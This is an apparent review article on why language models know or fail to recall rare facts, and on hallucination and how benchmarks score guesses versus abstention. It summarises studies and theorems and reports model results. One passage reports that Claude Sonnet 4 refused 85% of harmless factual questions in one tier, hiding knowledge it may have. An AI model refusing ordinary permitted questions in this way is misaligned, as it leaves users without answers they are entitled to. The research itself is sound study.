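In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many obscure facts they know. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

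Some of this close fit comes from the design of the test. Li asked six models of increasing size each question, assigned it to a tier based on the smallest model that answered it correctly, and discarded it if a larger model got it wrong. However, scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, showed a similarly close relationship with model size (*R*² = 0.90), though they were published for only ten of the models.

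Li also tested whether models had become better at storing facts over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, the gain was about two points a month. Li argues that better training can fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but a model can't infer the year a museum opened from other things it knows. It has to store the year, and specifying one year out of 500 takes about nine bits however good the training is.

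The forecast of a quadrillion parameters may have been too pessimistic, and the results by tier suggest why. In the fourth tier, accuracy rose by 30 points for each tenfold increase in size, but in the seventh and hardest it rose by only two. Models typically answer about 8% of the hardest questions correctly, so at that rate, reaching 50% would take nineteen more tenfold increases. But accuracy within a tier tends to follow an S-curve, staying low until models are large enough and then rising quickly. Extrapolating from the flat early part of such a curve would greatly overestimate the size needed. It is not yet known whether the hardest tier will follow the same curve.

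Li's results also support the earlier finding that coverage varies between facts about the same subject. For institutions and places with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. For those with articles in five languages or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models also gave the right founding year for towns much less often than the towns' prominence would suggest, and for academic journals more often than theirs would. Li suggests that references to journals are full of dates, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

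The scores depend on how the test treats mistakes and refusals. An earlier version deducted points for wrong answers, and every model scored close to zero in the hardest tier. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) showed in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* how much the size estimates depended on that penalty, and Li removed it. The best models now score about 22–28% in that tier. But a refusal still counts as not knowing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so it may know more than its score suggests.

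### Stored but out of reach

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may still have encoded it, and the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues can check for this. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the passage leading up to a missing name and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the article's order, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model answered each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be correct.

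The results for 13 models change the older account of rare facts, because the strongest models had stored almost all the facts (the 95–98% reported earlier) and rarity mainly affected whether they could recall them. Small models still fail to store many rare facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of all the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The table gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, using page views as a measure of popularity.

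| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The difference in recall looks larger partly because the recall test is stricter. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If success on each question were independent, a model would produce the figures in the second row by answering each question correctly 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, a difference of 7 points. Success on one question probably makes success on the others more likely, so the typical difference on a single question is probably between 7 and 21 points.

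Multiple-choice questions provide separate evidence that the models had stored more than they could recall. Most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The models did no worse on reversed questions when they only had to pick the answer from a list, so they had apparently stored the connection.

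Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for facts from the least-viewed pages and by 11 points for those from the most-viewed. In models designed to think before answering, it recovered at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded, compared with 40–65% of encoded facts. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

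Thinking helped less in other tests. Across Li's 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, it added an average of 2.3 percentage points, and nothing in the hardest tier. In the references test by Smith and colleagues, it raised Qwen3's score at 8 billion parameters but lowered it at 14 and 32 billion. This may be partly because thinking can only help a model recall facts it has stored, and most models probably never stored the ones in Li's hardest tier. Li also attributes many of the cases where thinking lowered scores to models refusing more often.

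All the facts in the encoding test come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training data. Other websites copy it, so even a page that few people read may appear in the training data many times. Page views measure how often people look up a subject, not how many documents state a fact about it.

Besides encyclopedic facts, the long tail described by Badhe and colleagues includes languages with little written text, customs in regions with little online presence, local laws, rare diseases and history that nobody has digitised. A model may handle common illnesses well and still fail on rare ones. In one test that Badhe and colleagues review, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant symptoms.

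The results from Li and from Smith and colleagues confirm that models can perform much worse than they do on Wikipedia facts, but neither test can distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall. The 95–98% figure is therefore strong evidence about encyclopedic facts but weak evidence about facts such as a private person's birthday. More thinking is unlikely to help a model with facts it never stored, and the model will need another source for them, such as retrieval.

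### Recognising an answer before being able to state it

Low coverage may leave a model able to confirm a fact but not to state it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the *generation-verification gap* in *The Future of Facts*. To study it, they invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences and repeatedly tested whether the models could state the correct answer, accept it as correct and reject a wrong one. Verification scores averaged performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.

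The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. More training usually closed this gap, though it never closed in one of the smallest models. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

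Verifying an answer is probably easier than stating it because verification only requires choosing between "true" and "false", while stating the answer requires finding the right sequence of tokens among all the ones the model could write.

Developers don't publish the training data of leading commercial models, so Davidson and colleagues used a natural experiment. They chose three kinds of numbers that people write about to different extents: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For dates from 2002 to 2024, they tested whether GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could state the correct figure, accept it when shown it and reject an altered one.

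For some older events, the models could neither state nor verify the figures. They could verify but not state figures that had better coverage, and could do both for those with the best coverage. Their ability to do both went back further in time for share prices than for basketball scores, and they never fully achieved it for lottery numbers. The researchers didn't count documents, so the link to coverage rests on the reasonable assumptions that share prices receive more attention than lottery draws and that the web contains more about recent events.

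A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the form of the question. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the two replies are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's 2.4%, both about 10% and neither about 18%.

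The model may have the full score stored in fewer than 70% of cases, because the altered scores differed by up to ten points, and a model that remembered only who won, or that the game was close, could reject some of them. GPT 5.4 also tended to say yes. Across the three subjects, it accepted 82% of correct figures but rejected only 64% of wrong ones.

Raising the models' reasoning setting from low to medium had almost no effect on how often they stated the right figure. The rate stayed at 45% for GPT 5.4 and went from 65% to 64% for the largest Gemini model. Calderon and colleagues did find gains from thinking on Wikipedia facts, but they compared thinking with no thinking at all, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of it. A little thinking may bring most of the benefit. There may also be fewer related facts to help a model recall a basketball score than a band's first concert.

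### When the correct answer changes

Many facts change over time, and an update often appears in few documents at first. Davidson and colleagues simulated this by taking models that had learned the invented facts and training them on the same sentences with new answers. When asked an open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify each answer separately, they tended to confirm both, which the researchers call a *multi-verse* state.

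The training sentences gave the new answer but didn't state that the old one was wrong, so they didn't directly teach the models to reject it. Ordinary text often omits this too. An article about a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one, let alone state that older articles are out of date.

The researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States, to look for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked the models whether a song held a certain position in a certain week. Some false claims named a song that had held the position in a nearby week, and others named a random song from near the top of the chart. The odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would correctly reject a false claim were about 40% lower when the song came from a nearby week, after allowing for the year and the number of weeks between the two dates.

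The chart is only a partial test of outdated knowledge. Each week's ranking remains true for that week, so a model could make these mistakes by confusing dates rather than by repeating an old answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks caused about as much confusion as songs from earlier ones, which fits date confusion better. GPT 5.4 made more mistakes with songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if old answers persist.

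## Why does a model give a wrong answer to a rare question instead of none?

A model that lacks a fact often invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Researchers call such a plausible false statement a *hallucination*. Low coverage in the training data explains why a model doesn't know somebody's birthday, but not why it names a date anyway. Part of the reason is that people who write about a birthday usually know it, so the training data has few examples of people saying they don't.

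Suppose that 95% of the texts that mention a person's birthday give a date and 5% say it is unknown. If the person is missing from the training data, the model has no basis for favouring any of the 365 dates. It could give "unknown" a probability of 5% and divide the rest equally among the dates. Its average penalty on such texts would then be 5.80. A more cautious model that gave "unknown" a probability of 95% would have an average penalty of 8.45. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, which names a date 95% of the time and is right in about one of every 365 attempts.

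### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala (2024) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model can learn a rule that settles whether 572 is less than 120,523, but no rule settles whether a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Ordinary text is full of such details, so a model that predicts text well has to give sentences about them some probability, and nearly all the sentences of this kind that it makes up will be false.

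The theorem applies to models that are close to *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements, so a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the text it learned from.

A calibrated model's error rate depends on how many facts its training data left out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we draw *N* statements independently from one source and set one aside, that statement is new compared with the rest exactly when it is a *singleton*, a fact that appears only once among the *N*. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often one more statement from the source would be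 new.

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears once, and the other 80 million concern four million better-known people with 20 mentions each. The *singleton rate* is the share of statements about people whose birthday appears once. Here it is 20%, even though 83% of the people are singletons. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. An ideal learner would remember the singletons perfectly. Its errors would come from the missing people, and the singleton rate only estimates how often they come up.

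### The lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, states that with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million training examples, this minimum would drop to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it would disappear.

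The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a calibrated learner that comes close to this minimum. It remembers every answer in its training data. For a person whose answer isn't there, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

δ is the difference between two shares, the share of the training text and the share of the model's output made up of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. Training tends to bring δ close to zero, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1 because that response is very rare in the training text.

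The newer proof relates a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in judging them. In the judging test, the model is given equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than 1/*E* probability, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. A calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. For birthdays missing from the training data, the model misjudges about half the statements. If these birthdays make up 20% of the questions, it misjudges about 10% of all statements, so its error rate when writing is at least roughly 20%. The same inequality applies to mistakes unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

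The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent and free of errors, that questions come up as often as they do in training, and that all answers are equally likely until the model has seen the right one. Errors in the data would probably raise the error rate, but the rate would be lower if users mostly asked about famous people. Many real facts are also only partly arbitrary. For example, a person's name gives a clue to their nationality. Kalai and colleagues use 20% as an illustration and did not measure it in a real corpus. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons and hallucinations.

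A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Researchers advertise their work, so most academic references appear many times, and the theorem gives no reason for a model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may explain invented references. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models gave more accurate references.

### Giving up calibration is not enough

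Post-training often makes models less calibrated, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that losing calibration doesn't by itself stop a model from hallucinating. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training statements are true, a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They prove that a model that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

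Suppose there are a billion possible statements, at most a million of them are true, and no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than any other. Each unseen statement then has at most about a 0.1% chance of being true. If such statements make up 20% of a model's output, there is at least a 95% probability that 19.6% or more of its output is false.

One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound doesn't depend on corpus size, so more data can help only if it reduces how much the model innovates.

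However, the result assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely, which rules out inference. Real models can infer some things. Abreu and colleagues found that their models combined facts from separate documents. The result is therefore most convincing for arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a sentence looked like a review, so the study provides little evidence about factual errors.

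Neither theorem implies that a finished assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text.

### When a popular neighbour takes over

When asked a rare question, a model often gives the answer to a similar, more popular one. Asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this *knowledge overshadowing* in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. It can happen even if every document about the rarer paper names the right author, because the model is drawing on documents that answer a different question.

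The researchers measured the effect by training models from scratch on random strings of tokens. Pairs of strings shared most of their tokens but differed in a short distinctive part and had different answers. The popular kind of string appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare kind. The relative hallucination rate *R* is how often a model gave the popular answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer to the popular prompt. If these figures were 40% and 80%, *R* would be 50%.

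This rate rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio *P*:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The researchers found the same relationship for model size and for the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one token out of seven, "singer", shows that the question isn't about a politician. A model completed this sentence with Kim Jong Un.

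The researchers used the lines fitted to random strings to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate, which is four percentage points when the actual rate is 50%. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives these relative rates for questions about when invented events happened.

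| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The logarithmic law fits these figures only loosely. For Llama 2, raising the ratio from 10:1 to 25:1 added about five points, but raising it from 50:1 to 100:1 added about twelve, even though that is a smaller proportional increase.

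The group also looked for overshadowing in OLMo, an open model with public training data. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. But with no mentions of female AI scientists, low coverage could explain the error just as well.

Larger models may not be more prone to overshadowing in the long run. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during training in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% and then fell as the models learned the rare strings. Early on, popular strings account for most of the loss, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, the rare strings make up more of the remaining loss. Larger models showed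 overshadowing sooner but recovered faster, so the measured effect of size may depend on when training stops. But these models saw the same data many times, and a large pretraining run may not repeat a rare fact often enough for the model to recover.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* tests a way to reduce overshadowing while a model generates its answer. The method removes the distinctive word from the prompt, checks what the model would then predict, and lowers the probability of answers that were likely even without that word. On one test, this raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8%. Generating several answers and choosing the most consistent one lowered accuracy to 16.4%, possibly because the popular error kept recurring.

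### Two names together are not yet a fact

A model can also answer with a name because it often appears near the names in the question. Asked for the capital of Canada, it may say Toronto, because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether models learn more than which names appear together. They trained existing models on statements about invented places, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten wordings for each fact. They compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were nearly equal, so the models had linked the names without learning what the statement meant.

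Llama 3 8B, trained this way, answered every simple question correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. The researchers then rewrote the training text so that the right city no longer appeared with the country more often than other cities did. Each passage assigned a colour to several cities and gave the colour of the country's capital, leaving the model to infer which city was the capital. After training on these passages, the model scored 100%, 98.8% and 92.5% on the same three tasks. A fact can therefore appear in many documents and still be hard for a model to use if they all state it in much the same way. This experiment covered only 20 pairs of facts, and pretraining data expresses well-known facts in far more ways.

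### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers usually judge the results with tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give it less credit than an answer containing factual errors. When "I don't know" earns zero, a random guess at a birthday scores better on average, with an expected 1/365 of a point.

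The remedy they propose is *open-rubric* evaluation, which deducts points for wrong answers and states the deduction in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Some school exams have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty so that the model can adjust. A model that doesn't know the penalty can lose out by abstaining when errors carry no penalty or by guessing when the penalty is high.

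Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem using two OpenAI models' results on the SimpleQA questions. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

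o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for *Nature*, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and declined 63.2%. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined just 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but gave only about six more correct answers, so it had mostly been right to decline.

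Some popular rankings now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The leading models scored only slightly above zero at launch, so they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Since the benchmark's launch, the company has removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from different dates are not strictly comparable.

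Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to about 10%, so even a leading model gave wrong answers about twice as often as it gave no full answer. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost everything.

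Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly and declined the rest would earn 11 of these 15 points. If it guessed on the rest instead and got one in ten right, it would earn 6.4.

### Errors that survive a second attempt

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models decline more often. A model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, at first without mentioning any penalty. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

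| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check improved all four models' scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers used a different check, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. That check slightly improved accuracy.

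The models mostly declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

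Checking for agreement between answers works well against errors that change from one attempt to the next, such as guesses at a birthday. But when Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok gave a wrong answer, they judged it consistent with their other answer about a third of the time. Claude, which had already declined about a third of the questions, did so for two-thirds of its wrong answers.

Penalties can't remove a shared error either if it has made the model confident. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions, and the ten it gets wrong repeat popular misconceptions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0, the model should answer every question, because it will earn 90 − 30 = 60 points. Declining is better only if the penalty exceeds 9, and the model would then withhold the ninety correct answers too, because it is equally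 confident in all of them.

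## What happens to common sense that nobody bothers to state?

A fact can be rare in writing because few people know it, like a private person's birthday, or because everybody does. Nobody tells a friend that they breathed all morning, and a novelist who sends a character across a room doesn't add that the character's legs moved.

Common sense often goes unstated because speakers give only as much information as the listener needs, a habit the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975 as the maxim of quantity. Listeners fill in the rest from what they already know. A language model trained only on text lacks that background knowledge, and unusual events appear in its training data more often than ordinary ones.

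### Counting murders and breaths

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured the effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000. "Inhaled" was almost six times as frequent as "exhaled". References to somebody's eyes outnumbered those to somebody's spleen by about 390 to one.

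They also compared mentions of accidents with American transport statistics for 2006.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,749,000 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,000 |
| Plane | 83 | 79.7 million | 604,000 |

There were over 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. (The comparison is rough, because the web text covers other years and countries too.)

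Reporting bias doesn't always make rare things appear more often than common ones, though. "Brown hair" still appears more often than "red hair", by 595,000 to 383,000, although red hair is much rarer than those figures suggest. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people mention expected things they care about and leave out unusual but trivial ones, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. The bias also varies by genre. A system therefore can't recover the real rates by applying one fixed correction to the counts.

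### The colour of a banana

In Google Books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", presumably because people who see a yellow one just call it a banana. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used colours to test whether language models absorb this kind of bias.

They first needed a measure of typical colours that didn't come from text. Paid online workers read the names of common objects and rated, from 1 to 5, how often each object came in each of 11 colours. The researchers turned the ratings into percentages and averaged them across workers. Every batch included spinach, and they rejected any batch in which the worker rated spinach 50% green or less. This gave them colour distributions for 521 objects, which they sorted into three groups.

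For comparison, they counted how often each colour word came directly before an object's name in Google Books. They then gave models unfinished sentences such as "Most bananas are" and recorded which of the 11 colours was the most probable continuation.

| | One typical colour | Two to four typical colours | Any colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | carrot, spinach | apple, street light | shirt, car |
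| Mentions that include a colour | 5.6% | 9.7% | 20.3% |
| Top colour correct, Google Books counts | 43.9% | 30.3% | 33.9% |
| Top colour correct, GPT-2 | 40.4% | 29.8% | 40.0% |
| Top colour correct, RoBERTa | 42.9% | 33.2% | 36.5% |

The first row of percentages illustrates Grice's maxim, since writers mention a colour least often when readers can guess it. The models did only about as well as the raw counts, even though the researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. For objects with one typical colour, the models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text counts and 0.40 with the human judgments. Paik and colleagues also concluded that models did worst on these objects, but the evidence for that is weaker. The average correlation with human judgments was only slightly higher, at 0.43, for objects that can be any colour, and correlations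 differed far more than that between individual objects.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better. They also found that the most common colour for a penguin in Wikipedia is blue. This distortion has a different cause, the species name "blue penguin".

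All these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models gave the right colour for objects with one typical colour, with either no examples or five in the prompt.

| Model and parameters (estimated for GPT-3) | No examples | Five examples |
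|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |

The Google Books counts score 43.9% on the same objects. With five examples, PaLM's correlation with human judgments across all 521 objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while its correlation with the text counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The improvement therefore didn't come from copying the counts more closely. The examples in the prompt also mattered a great deal, perhaps mainly because they made clear that the question was about typical colours, since five examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 objects.

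### How text reveals what it leaves out

A model can get past the bias by using more of the context. Suppose a corpus contains "green banana" 430 times and "yellow banana" 100 times, but also contains 20 sentences that begin "Most bananas are", of which 19 continue with "yellow". Counting word pairs gives green 81% of the time, whereas a model that has learned what follows the whole phrase gives yellow 95% of the time. People who write "green banana" aren't saying what colour most bananas are, so the answer share favoured yellow all along. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned from longer passages or from words such as "most", but they didn't test either explanation and didn't have the models' own training data to count.

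Text also contains indirect evidence. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that give away what the writer takes for granted:

- "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks.
- "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day.
- "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some.

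In 2013, researchers had to write rules to extract such knowledge. Training a model to predict the next token can teach it this knowledge without any rules, because having learned that dropped glasses break improves its prediction of the "but" in the second sentence. This is a plausible account of how models could learn unstated common sense, though the colour experiments don't show that it happened in PaLM or GPT-3.

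### What captions leave out

Size has helped less with images. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, and people who caption pictures also leave out the obvious. Someone posting a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't mention that it shows 37 people. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of information in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They searched for telltale words and checked samples by hand to exclude false matches such as "right of way". They then tested whether models could choose or complete the correct description of an image. ViT-H/14 is one of the larger models in OpenCLIP, a family of open models trained only on LAION.

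| | Share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | GPT-4o | o1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of") | 0.1% | 26.0% | 91.5% | 97.6% | 25.0% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 60.0% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| Negation ("not red") | 0.1% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 64.7% | 25.0% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 59.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 50.0% |

OpenCLIP scored below chance on negation because it tends to ignore "not". The test offered four captions such as "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of them true, and the model favoured captions naming features that the image did show. Across 32 OpenCLIP models, larger size and more training did not improve scores on position or events, and improved negation scores very little. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores.

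Colours may be easier because they carry over from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas a moment before a football match looks nothing like a moment before an exam. GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, did much better than OpenCLIP on most of the tests. OpenAI doesn't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better captions, from size or, in o1's case, from reasoning before it answers.

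Kamath and colleagues also showed that people can supply the missing information when asked. Under one standard set of instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions requested both, the shares for the same 100 images were 52% and 44%. Further training on a mixture with 39% counting examples raised an open model's counting score to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain was small, but it came from changing what the data mentioned.

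### Ordinary reasoning about obscure people

Answering a question often takes both common sense and facts. To judge whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president, a model needs their dates in office and the unstated rule that two people can only meet if their times overlap. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) takes questions and claims like this one from existing tests and replaces the famous names with obscure ones. The Obama question became one about two council members, Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi. The full set has 3,300 true-or-false items.

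Accuracy fell from 88% on the original versions of the questions to 67% on the obscure ones for o1, and from 83% to 64% for GPT-4o. Guessing would get about half of the questions right. Both models still answered 97% of the obscure questions.

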